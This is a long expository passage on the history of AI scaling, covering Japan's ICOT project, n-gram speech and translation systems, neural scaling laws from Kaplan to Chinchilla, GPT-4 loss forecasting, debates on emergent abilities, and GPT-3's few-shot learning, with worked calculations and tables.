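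Makers of general-purpose processors sold far more of them, so they could afford to keep releasing faster designs. American machines built for Lisp, then a leading language for AI, were losing ground in the same way. *Report on ICOT* observed that there was now little interest in special processors for either Lisp or Prolog. According to Shapiro, some of his fellow evaluators thought spending so much on hardware had been a mistake. Tarnlund was more forgiving, because Japan was strong in hardware and a good place for such experiments, but he agreed that ICOT could have obtained several of its results with more off-the-shelf equipment.

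The manufacturers also lost interest, which Feigenbaum attributes to the lack of applications that customers found effective and to the project's sole reliance on a programming language outside the mainstream. A MITI committee rated the research highly by academic standards but concluded that it was too far from market demand for companies to sell products based on it within a few years.

Nobody wanted to buy a PIM because of competition from ordinary computers, but that competition can't explain the programs' limited ability. Workstations ran KL1 faster than the PIMs' own processors did, and people still had to write down the knowledge the programs used.

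### What the project left behind

The 1992 evaluations are mostly favorable, but most came from researchers in the same field who wanted the work to continue. Shapiro, one of these researchers, described their workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with one speaker after another praising the project and asking for an extension. The researchers' interest in an extension is a good reason to discount their praise and take their criticisms seriously.

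Some of the praise was specific enough to take seriously. The evaluators singled out PIMOS, a complete operating system written in a logic language, and Guarded Horn Clauses, the simple and elegant language on which KL1 was based. Before the project, it was far from certain whether programs of this kind would speed up in proportion to the number of processors. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) thanked the Japanese researchers for running the experiment and finding that in a number of cases they nearly did. Theorem provers are especially hard to speed up this way because nobody can predict which branches of the search will grow, so the system has to divide the work among processors as it runs.

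The project also trained people. About 30 of its researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, by Uchida's count, and many earned doctorates for their work on it. Gallaire predicted that Japanese companies would draw heavily on the skills of ICOT's engineers when they began to build their own parallel systems. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the largest effect abroad was on how governments organised research. He recalled that before the project, European companies and universities had little contact with each other, even within one country.

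By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's free software, and dozens of universities had used KLIC to teach parallel programming. MITI's funding ended the following March, and ICOT closed.

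## Speech recognition and machine translation: learned systems that improved with data

While ICOT was building machines to reason from hand-written rules, an IBM group led since the early 1970s by the information theorist Frederick Jelinek was building speech recognisers that learned from data. The group counted which words followed which in a large body of text, rather than writing down the rules of English, and used the counts to guess what a speaker had probably said. IBM researchers later used the same approach to translate French, and by 2007 Google was applying it to trillions of words.

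Speech recognition and machine translation systems learned from data and improved steadily with more of it, decades before ChatGPT. Nobody now calls them general, but their builders never promised they would be, so they don't count as failed scaling bets. They are useful as a control case, because a feature that defenders of language models call new is not enough to produce AGI if these systems already had it.

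### Predicting a word from counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and an n-gram language model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Take n = 2, and suppose that the whole training text is four sentences:

```
the train left early
the train left late
the bus left early
the train was late
```

"Train" occurs three times and "left" follows it twice, so the model gives "left" a probability of 2/3 after "train". In the same way, "train" has a probability of 3/4 after "the", and "early" has 2/3 after "left". Every sentence starts with "the". The probability of "the train left early" is the product:

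1 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/3

"The bus was late" is good English, but its probability is zero because "was" never follows "bus" in the text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a Google patent application (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), describes a fix called backing off, which takes little computation. If a sequence is missing from the table, the program looks up a sequence one word shorter and multiplies its frequency by a penalty. "Was" is one of the 16 words in the text, so with a penalty of 0.4 it scores 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025 after "bus". It gets the same score after "early", because the table doesn't record that "bus" is more like "train" than like an adverb.

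Translation needs another model as well. To translate a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The language model supplies P(e), the probability that e occurs in English. A translation model, trained on texts that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings, supplies P(f | e), the probability of the French text f as a translation of e. Speech recognition works the same way, with sounds in place of French. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound alike, so the recogniser needs the language model to choose between them.

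### A thousand times more text

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who worked at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before designing a better algorithm, they decided to see how existing ones performed with far more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tested this on sets of words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". They hid the word in each sentence and had a program choose which member of the set belonged there. Nobody had to label the correct answers, since any well-edited text already contains them.

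Earlier work on this problem had used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four kinds of learning program on successively larger portions and tested them on a million words from the Wall Street Journal, which they had kept out of the training text. Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text, all the way to a billion words. They also gave separate figures for two pairs:

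| Words | Accuracy with 1 million words | Accuracy with 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then, than | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| among, between | 81.8% | 90.2% |

A small experiment would not have shown this. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill trained a program on portions of a single million-word collection, and its accuracy seemed to be levelling off near the full million words. The ranking of the programs also changed with more data. The simplest, which counted only the words immediately before and after the gap, was among the best with a million words of training and the worst with a billion.

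Banko and Brill suggested that researchers spend less effort comparing algorithms on small collections of text and more on enlarging the collections. Sutskever gave Patel much the same argument for scaling 24 years later.

It is harder to predict how far such a curve will continue. Accuracy can't keep rising by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in data, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. It may instead follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error rate by a constant proportion. A straight line and a power law both fit the two published figures for "among" and "between". After a further thousandfold increase in text, the error rate would be 1.4 per cent on the straight line and 5.3 per cent under the power law.

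### Translation with trillions of words

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes how Google's translation team trained language models on up to two trillion tokens, producing tables of up to 300 billion n-grams. The team handled unseen sequences with a method so crude that they named it Stupid Backoff. As the training text grew, its quality came close to that of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method.

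The usual score for translation quality is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with human translations, on a scale up to 100. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) reports that the Google team gained about 0.5 BLEU points for each doubling of the news text used to train the language model, but only about 0.15 for each doubling of general web text. At the lower rate, a thousandfold increase in text, or ten doublings, would add 1.5 points. Monz's own Arabic-to-English system scored about 46 before he added anything, so the gain from more text is dependable but small.

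Larger language models also improved speech recognition in Google's Voice Search, reducing both the share of words the system got wrong and the share of searches that went wrong as a result. Google's *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2012) reports these results, with training on as many as 230 billion words.

### Power laws in four fields

By the mid-2010s, neural networks were replacing tables of counts, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu measured how they improved with data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, divided each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, covering a range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold. For each portion they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on data held back from training. They then fitted the formula

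error = α × m^β

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. The formula fitted well in all four fields they tried. The last column below is arithmetic from their exponents.

| Task | What the error measures | β | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
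| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Next-word prediction, the task today's language models are trained on, improved more slowly with scale than any of the other tasks. The tasks use different measures, so halving the loss is not equivalent to halving the number of wrong labels. Still, the heavy resource demands of scaling that Ord complains about were already visible in 2017.

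Changes of design moved the whole curve up or down without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of neural network for word prediction, for example, had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues also found power-law gains in a 2016 speech recognition study co-authored by Dario Amodei, and they read Banko and Brill's results as a power law too.

### Where the curves flattened

The best-known plateau was in conversational speech. Researchers tested their recognisers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers. Error rates fell quickly during the 1990s and then much more slowly for most of the following decade. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft reported cutting a recogniser's error rate from about 27 per cent to under 19 per cent by replacing one component with a deep neural network and using the same training recordings.

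The older recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, each producing a short slice of sound. Engineers described the sounds each state could produce with a mixture of bell curves, and the neural network replaced these mixtures. The improvement shows that the recordings contained a good deal of information that the older design failed to extract, so lack of data can't fully explain the plateau. It doesn't prove that the older design had reached a hard limit.

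A neural network can hit a limit of this kind because it is too small. In the Baidu experiments, larger speech models kept improving for longer as the amount of audio grew. A model with 1.7 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours.

An n-gram model grows by adding entries to its table, most obviously by counting longer sequences. Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, measured the benefit on one short English document, using counts from Google. The model's loss was 13.7 bits per word with single words and 9.3 with pairs. After that the gains shrank, with losses of 8.58 bits for four-word sequences, 8.55 for five and 8.53 for six. The six-word result is roughly 1.5 bits per character, about twice the figure Gwern gives for people.

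Longer sequences help so little because most of them never recur. A vocabulary of a million words, the size Google used for Voice Search, allows 10³⁰ different five-word sequences, while Google's table held 12 billion n-grams. Most of those 10³⁰ sequences are nonsense, but many sensible ones are also missing from any table. In an example from Monz, an Arabic-to-English system wrote "press statements of controversial" instead of "controversial press statements". The correct phrase did not occur in the training text, and the model had no way to use the general rule that English adjectives come before nouns. More text would supply that phrase without teaching the model the rule.

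Banko and Brill found the same kind of limit when they examined a sample of the errors that one of their programs still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had not appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42 per cent, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". For these, Banko and Brill wrote, "simply adding more data will not help", because the program looked only at nearby words. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the shape of the curve did not show that more data would leave about two-fifths of the remaining errors uncorrected.

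Machine translation allows a direct comparison of two methods on the same data. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, show BLEU scores for systems trained on eleven amounts of text. One system translated phrase by phrase from tables of counts and had a large n-gram language model, and the other was a neural network. With the least text, the phrase-based system scored 21.8 and the neural system 1.6. With the most, they scored 30.4 and 31.1. The last increase in text raised the phrase-based score by 0.3 points and the neural score by 0.8.

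Anyone comparing the two methods on small collections of training data would have abandoned the neural network. Someone extrapolating from the phrase-based curve could have made a reasonable forecast of that method's performance, but would have poorly predicted how well machines would eventually translate. A measured curve describes only one method, which can improve smoothly towards a limit set by its own design.

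### Which of the three features these systems had

IBM's and Google's systems built their n-gram tables from data, so they avoided the manual entry of knowledge that held back Cyc. This worked best where ordinary text contained the right answers, as it does for predicting words or choosing between "then" and "than". Other tasks still needed people to label the data. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, although they thought better tools could make it far cheaper. They also had their programs label new text. For choosing between "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8 to 83.4 per cent, then fell to 82.5 per cent as the programs added more of their own labels. With correct labels, it reached 90.2 per cent.

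Researchers had also measured returns to scale in speech recognition and machine translation, so language models were not the first AI method with measured returns. Hestness and colleagues recommended larger training sets and more computation as "a lower-risk complement" to the search for better designs. The older measurements were better in that they often tracked performance on the task users cared about, such as getting words right, whereas loss is only indirectly related to general intelligence. But they were less useful for planning. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that earlier studies had established that power laws in data existed but had not provided a tool to predict how well a specified model would perform. The neural scaling laws that came next were meant to provide one.

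These systems lacked broad transfer. Google's *A Billion Words* lists predictive keyboards, speech recognition, translation, spelling correction and query suggestions among the uses of language models, so the same technique was useful in many products. But engineers often built a separate model for each product, because people order their words differently in search queries than on web pages. Even moving a model from one kind of text to another worsened its performance, as the Google team's results for news and web text suggest. An n-gram model could only estimate how likely a string of words was, so every product also needed other components, trained on their own data.

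*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, likens today's language models to the hidden Markov models of the 1980s because both use huge amounts of training data to choose a plausible next word. The comparison is fair as a description of the training task, but it leaves out how differently the two represent what they learn and how much more a neural network can do with it. A table that ranked English sentences for a translation system, for example, could not answer a question about one of them.

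## GPT-2 to GPT-4: what the scaling laws predicted

By 2019, researchers knew that a neural network's error falls as a power law in its training data, but they had no formula that a company could use to plan an expensive training run. In January 2020, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI published one that covered model size and compute as well as data. Three years later, OpenAI reported that it had correctly forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting the same kind of formula to far smaller models.

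### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. They measured loss in nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a model with a loss of 2 nats typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or 14 per cent. They found three power laws, each of which holds when only one quantity limits the model:

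```
L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050
```

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and token positions), and D is the number of training tokens. C is compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days), each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The third law assumes that the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how the developer splits text into tokens. The shape of the network has little effect, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth altered the loss by only a few per cent.

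With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

The compute law predicted GPT-3's loss closely. GPT-3 took 3,640 PF-days to train, and for that much compute the law gives a loss of 1.76 nats. OpenAI's later fit to the GPT-3 models, which Gwern uses in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives 1.73. The training texts differed, so the agreement may be partly luck.

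Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail eventually, because nobody can predict natural text perfectly. With enough compute, the third law gives a lower loss than the second allows for the amount of data used. They estimated that this conflict begins at about 10,000 PF-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that their figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Ord estimates that GPT-4 used about 230,000 PF-days.

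### A floor under the loss

A better formula arrived before GPT-4 did. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which would still be unsure of the next word because writers have choices. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Those two terms make up the reducible loss. The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × N × D operations.

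Here is what the formula gives for three models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues' advice to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They predicted that a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's Gopher, trained with about the same compute on about four times as much text, would beat it. They built Chinchilla, also at DeepMind, to test this. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its score of 67.5 per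 cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was more than seven points higher.

The earlier advice to favor model size over data looked odd because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, loss in the first set of laws falls faster with data than with model size. Kaplan and colleagues based their advice on a separate fit to how loss fell during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a fault in how they had measured that. Training works best if the size of each adjustment to the model shrinks on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length throughout, so short runs gave worse results than they could have. This distorted the comparison between small and large compute budgets and made it seem that most of any increase in compute should go to model size.

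Halving the reducible loss means halving both terms. The size term halves when N grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, and the data term halves when D grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it must grow by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90.

The figures of ninety and a million aren't directly comparable, because the first is the increase in compute needed to halve reducible loss and the second is the increase needed to halve total loss. Ninety times Chinchilla's compute would cut its reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.12, but its total loss would fall only 6 per cent, from 1.94 to 1.81. The older law predicts a 20 per cent fall in total loss for the same increase, even though its exponent is smaller. That exponent is small because the older formula has no floor, so it has to describe both the part of the loss that can shrink and the part that can't.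 Under the newer law, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because the result would be below E.

The newer law also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. One cause of the poor fit was rounding: the data exponent should have been 0.2849, and cutting it to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 per cent. The other was that the fitting program averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The corrected fit is

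L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, which is less than under the original fit, and Chinchilla has only 0.16 nats of reducible loss left instead of 0.25. The floor, E, is an extrapolation to infinite model size and data. It moved by 0.13 nats when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same kind of formula to much the same data, which is a reason not to treat it as a measured fact about language.

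The correction did not change the practical advice. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla based on two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically why this ratio changes so little with scale. The ratio is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where α and β are the size and data exponents, and that power is close to zero when the two exponents are nearly equal.

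### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the strongest advance test of these laws. OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c to models each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is added. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast matched GPT-4's final loss.

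OpenAI measured that loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It did not publish GPT-4's size, compute or training data, so nobody else could repeat the calculation. Even so, OpenAI had forecast the result of a very expensive run across four orders of magnitude of compute. Lenat could not do this for Cyc, and Banko and Brill's curves for choosing between confusable words described runs that had already finished.

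OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model passes if its Python code works. It fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate), which falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

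OpenAI's forecast of the pass rate on coding problems is better evidence than a forecast of loss, because users want working code. ICOT could forecast how fast its machines would run a program, but not how well the program would argue a legal case. OpenAI's method requires problems that smaller models can already solve at least occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate indistinguishable from zero. It can't forecast when a model will first do something that no smaller model has done, and a bet on AGI depends on many new abilities of this kind.

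OpenAI's exam results show how unevenly ability can improve from one model to the next:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam, out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| Biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 | 87 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 | 30 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |

On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 was in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. OpenAI attributes most of the exam performance to pretraining, so later training on human feedback probably doesn't explain the pattern. Someone given GPT-4's loss in advance would not have known which exam scores would double and which would stay the same.

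### From the curves to general intelligence

Gwern's scaling hypothesis is the best-known attempt to bridge that gap. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works on many kinds of data, they need only train larger and larger versions for sophisticated behaviour to appear. Gwern argues that this happens because such behaviour is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its training data, and compares it to the way human brains resemble scaled-up versions of other primates' brains.

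Arithmetic shows how this might happen. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to store a general method of addition, so memorising is easier at first. But the internet contains far too many different sums for any network to memorise. With enough data, the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them, so training tends to produce it. Gwern expects causal reasoning and logic to develop in the same way, and took GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few examples as a sign that something like this had begun.

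Gwern appears to mix units in concluding that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, and the second appears to be in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. That is much closer to the 19 per cent that Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts for a 75-fold increase in compute. The correction helps Gwern's case in one way, because it means that a large jump in ability came with a smaller improvement in loss than Gwern calculated.

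Gwern argues that a model that predicted text better than people do, with a loss below about 0.7 bits per character, would have to understand nearly everything people understand. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their text. At that rate, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, so GPT-3 may already have passed that threshold in 2020. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and people have little practice at guessing the next character. But GPT-3's successor still scored below nine-tenths of bar exam candidates. A model can apparently predict text better than people through its knowledge of names, phrases and formats while reasoning much worse than they do. If so, no particular loss value marks the arrival of general intelligence.

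The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written between GPT-3 and GPT-4, predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weak at the reasoning itself, and the improvement would achieve little. This prediction did not hold for GPT-4. It scored 92 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems, against 57 per cent for GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had included some practice problems from the same collection in GPT-4's training data. The essay also allowed that language models might one day become parts of an AGI, which remains possible.

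### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are near zero in small models and then rise sharply above a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes partly from how researchers score answers. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score rises. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the debate that followed the 2022 report.

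If an answer is ten tokens long and the model must get every token right, its chance of success is e^(−10 × loss), where the loss is averaged over those ten tokens. In the following table, the loss halves with each row.

| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
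| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The middle column shows the model improving all along, although a reader who looked only at the last column of the first two rows would conclude that it couldn't do the task.

Wei answered that exact correctness is often what matters in practice, and that researchers struggle to identify in advance which smoother measure will predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues give good reason to doubt that anything abrupt happens inside the model. But Wei's point matters more for the scaling bet, because a program that is 95 per cent correct may not run at all.

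*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) uses the same reasoning to derive a scaling law for task pass rates. If the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of model size N, the pass rate is e^(−cN^−α), where c and α are constants for the task. Researchers can then measure a small model's tiny pass rate by sampling answers until one passes, and extrapolate to larger models. But the derivation assumes that the loss on every token of the answer approaches zero as models grow, and therefore that a large enough model would always pass. Whether a larger model would pass at all is still in dispute for abilities that no model has yet shown.

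A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 20 to 30 per cent, but raises a tempting wrong option from 10 to 40, its loss on the correct answer improves even though it now picks the wrong one.

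Scores can even fall with scale. In Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a gamble by its odds rather than its outcome, scores fell with size among OpenAI's smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. No extrapolation from the smaller models would have predicted the reversal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concludes that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, even though scaling has improved performance on many of them. Lourie and colleagues (2025) pooled published results on task performance and found a dependable trend in only a minority of cases. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast succeeded, but developers therefore cannot expect the same success for every ability.

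### Whether the returns are poor

The scaling laws may count against the bet even where they predict well. In his Forethought essay, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and inverts Kaplan and colleagues' exponents. He finds that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. Ord concludes that the laws show "poor but predictable scaling".

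The 20th power comes from including the part of the loss that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model less able. They suggested that the distance from this irreducible floor is a more meaningful measure, and that a small drop in that distance might bring a large gain in quality. By this measure, with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, compute grows as about the 6.5th power of accuracy, so Ord's objection still holds but is weaker.

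He also argues that Hoffmann and colleagues' results make the outlook worse, because their plot of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. A floor on the loss would produce such a bend even if the reducible loss followed a perfect power law, so the bend doesn't show that the reducible loss is harder to remove than the law implies.

Progress can be fast despite poor returns on resources if resources grow quickly. Ord cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that training compute was rising fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these equal a twelvefold annual increase in effective compute. At that rate, the 90-fold increase required by Hoffmann and colleagues' law takes less than two years, and the millionfold increase required by Kaplan and colleagues' law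 takes less than six.

Ord himself gives the main reply to his argument, which is that a model's value need not follow its loss. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, a company can continue until it runs out of chips, electricity or text. A LessWrong post, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, makes the related point that a $100,000 query might be worth the money if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Gwern also objects to how the term "diminishing returns" is used, and argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that it properly means results worse than the known power laws predict, since those laws already include diminishing returns.

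CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated one model's pass rate and estimated that a version costing a billion dollars would reach about 80 per cent and one costing a trillion dollars only 90. Users had already exceeded both figures by finding better ways to apply existing models. That result fits the claim that scale will work with additions better than the claim that scale alone will be enough.

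Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues more broadly against equating size with ability. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and she returned to the subject in a later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports her examples from the later paper: Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

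The evidence from task scores mostly supports her on that last point. The examples are weaker evidence, because parameters are only one of the inputs. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size by training on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues' law predicted. A small new model that beats a large old one may have had more or better data, a better design, or both. Showing that scaling had stopped working would require a larger model that was no better than a smaller one built by the same method.

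### Larger runs in 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had not bent. Later evidence is harder to interpret. When a large new model disappoints, its loss may be higher than forecast, or it may have fallen as predicted without users noticing much difference. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases if the developer keeps the model's compute and loss secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's compute.

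*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on their own data. The formula fits the complete set of runs well, but when it was fitted only to runs that used less compute, its predictions for the larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. The paper proposes a rival formula, which creates an incentive to find fault with this one. Still, OpenAI's success with GPT-4 came from carefully matched models inside one company, and the paper's result is a warning against assuming that this success carries over to any published law, however large the gap in compute.

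In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) wrote that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled, and expected slower progress from compute as a result. A stall could mean that larger training runs were no longer worth their cost, or that companies had found better uses for the same chips, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Either way, a stall leaves the scaling laws untested at larger scales rather than refuted.

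*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has historically grown exponentially, and that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the expense. This compute includes more than pretraining, so the finding doesn't contradict Ord. The paper also warns that the growth can't last if revenue stops keeping pace. Developers would then have to slow down even if every new model's loss still matched the formula's prediction exactly.

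## GPT-3 and its successors: how far one training run carries over to other tasks

An n-gram model could help with translation or spelling, but engineers had to build the rest of each product separately. Neural language models reduced this work. By 2018, developers were pretraining one network on general text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of a specific task. Each new task still required thousands of examples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands.

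In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web. They then tested it on translation, arithmetic, general knowledge and dozens of other tasks without fine-tuning, which would have adjusted its parameters further. They described or demonstrated each task only in the prompt, the text that a model has to continue. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains worked examples, usually between 10 and 100. One-shot learning uses a single example, and zero-shot learning uses only an instruction.

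### One prompt, step by step

In one test, GPT-3 had to remove stray symbols from a word. A prompt with one example looks like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

First, a program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are mostly short fragments because the symbols break up the words. The network then processes them and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary text, the token after an equals sign might well be a number. Here, the line above has a word broken up by symbols on the left and the clean word on the right, so the first piece of "reciprocal" becomes much more probable. The program adds that piece to the end of the text and runs the network again for the next piece, until the word is complete.

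GPT-3's parameters don't change while it processes a prompt, and it retains nothing from the prompt afterwards. The examples still make a large difference. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 recovered 8 per cent of the words with the instruction alone, 45 per cent with one example, and 67 per cent with a hundred.

### The effect of model size

The team trained seven smaller models on the same amount of text. The table gives results for four of the eight models on general-knowledge questions and Romanian-to-English translation (scored in BLEU points).

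| Parameters | Questions, no examples | Questions, 64 examples | Translation, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.8% | 5.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.6% | 19.6% | 29.2 |
| 13 billion | 8.2% | 33.5% | 37.0 |
| 175 billion | 14.4% | 41.5% | 39.5 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's question-answering score by 4 points and the largest's by 27. In translation, GPT-3 came within half a point of the best existing system, which had been fine-tuned on 608,000 labelled examples.

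Arithmetic improved more abruptly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 per cent of the time, but five-digit numbers only about 10 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and almost never solved harder problems. An answer counted only if every digit was right, so the scoring may explain part of this jump, as it may for other abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

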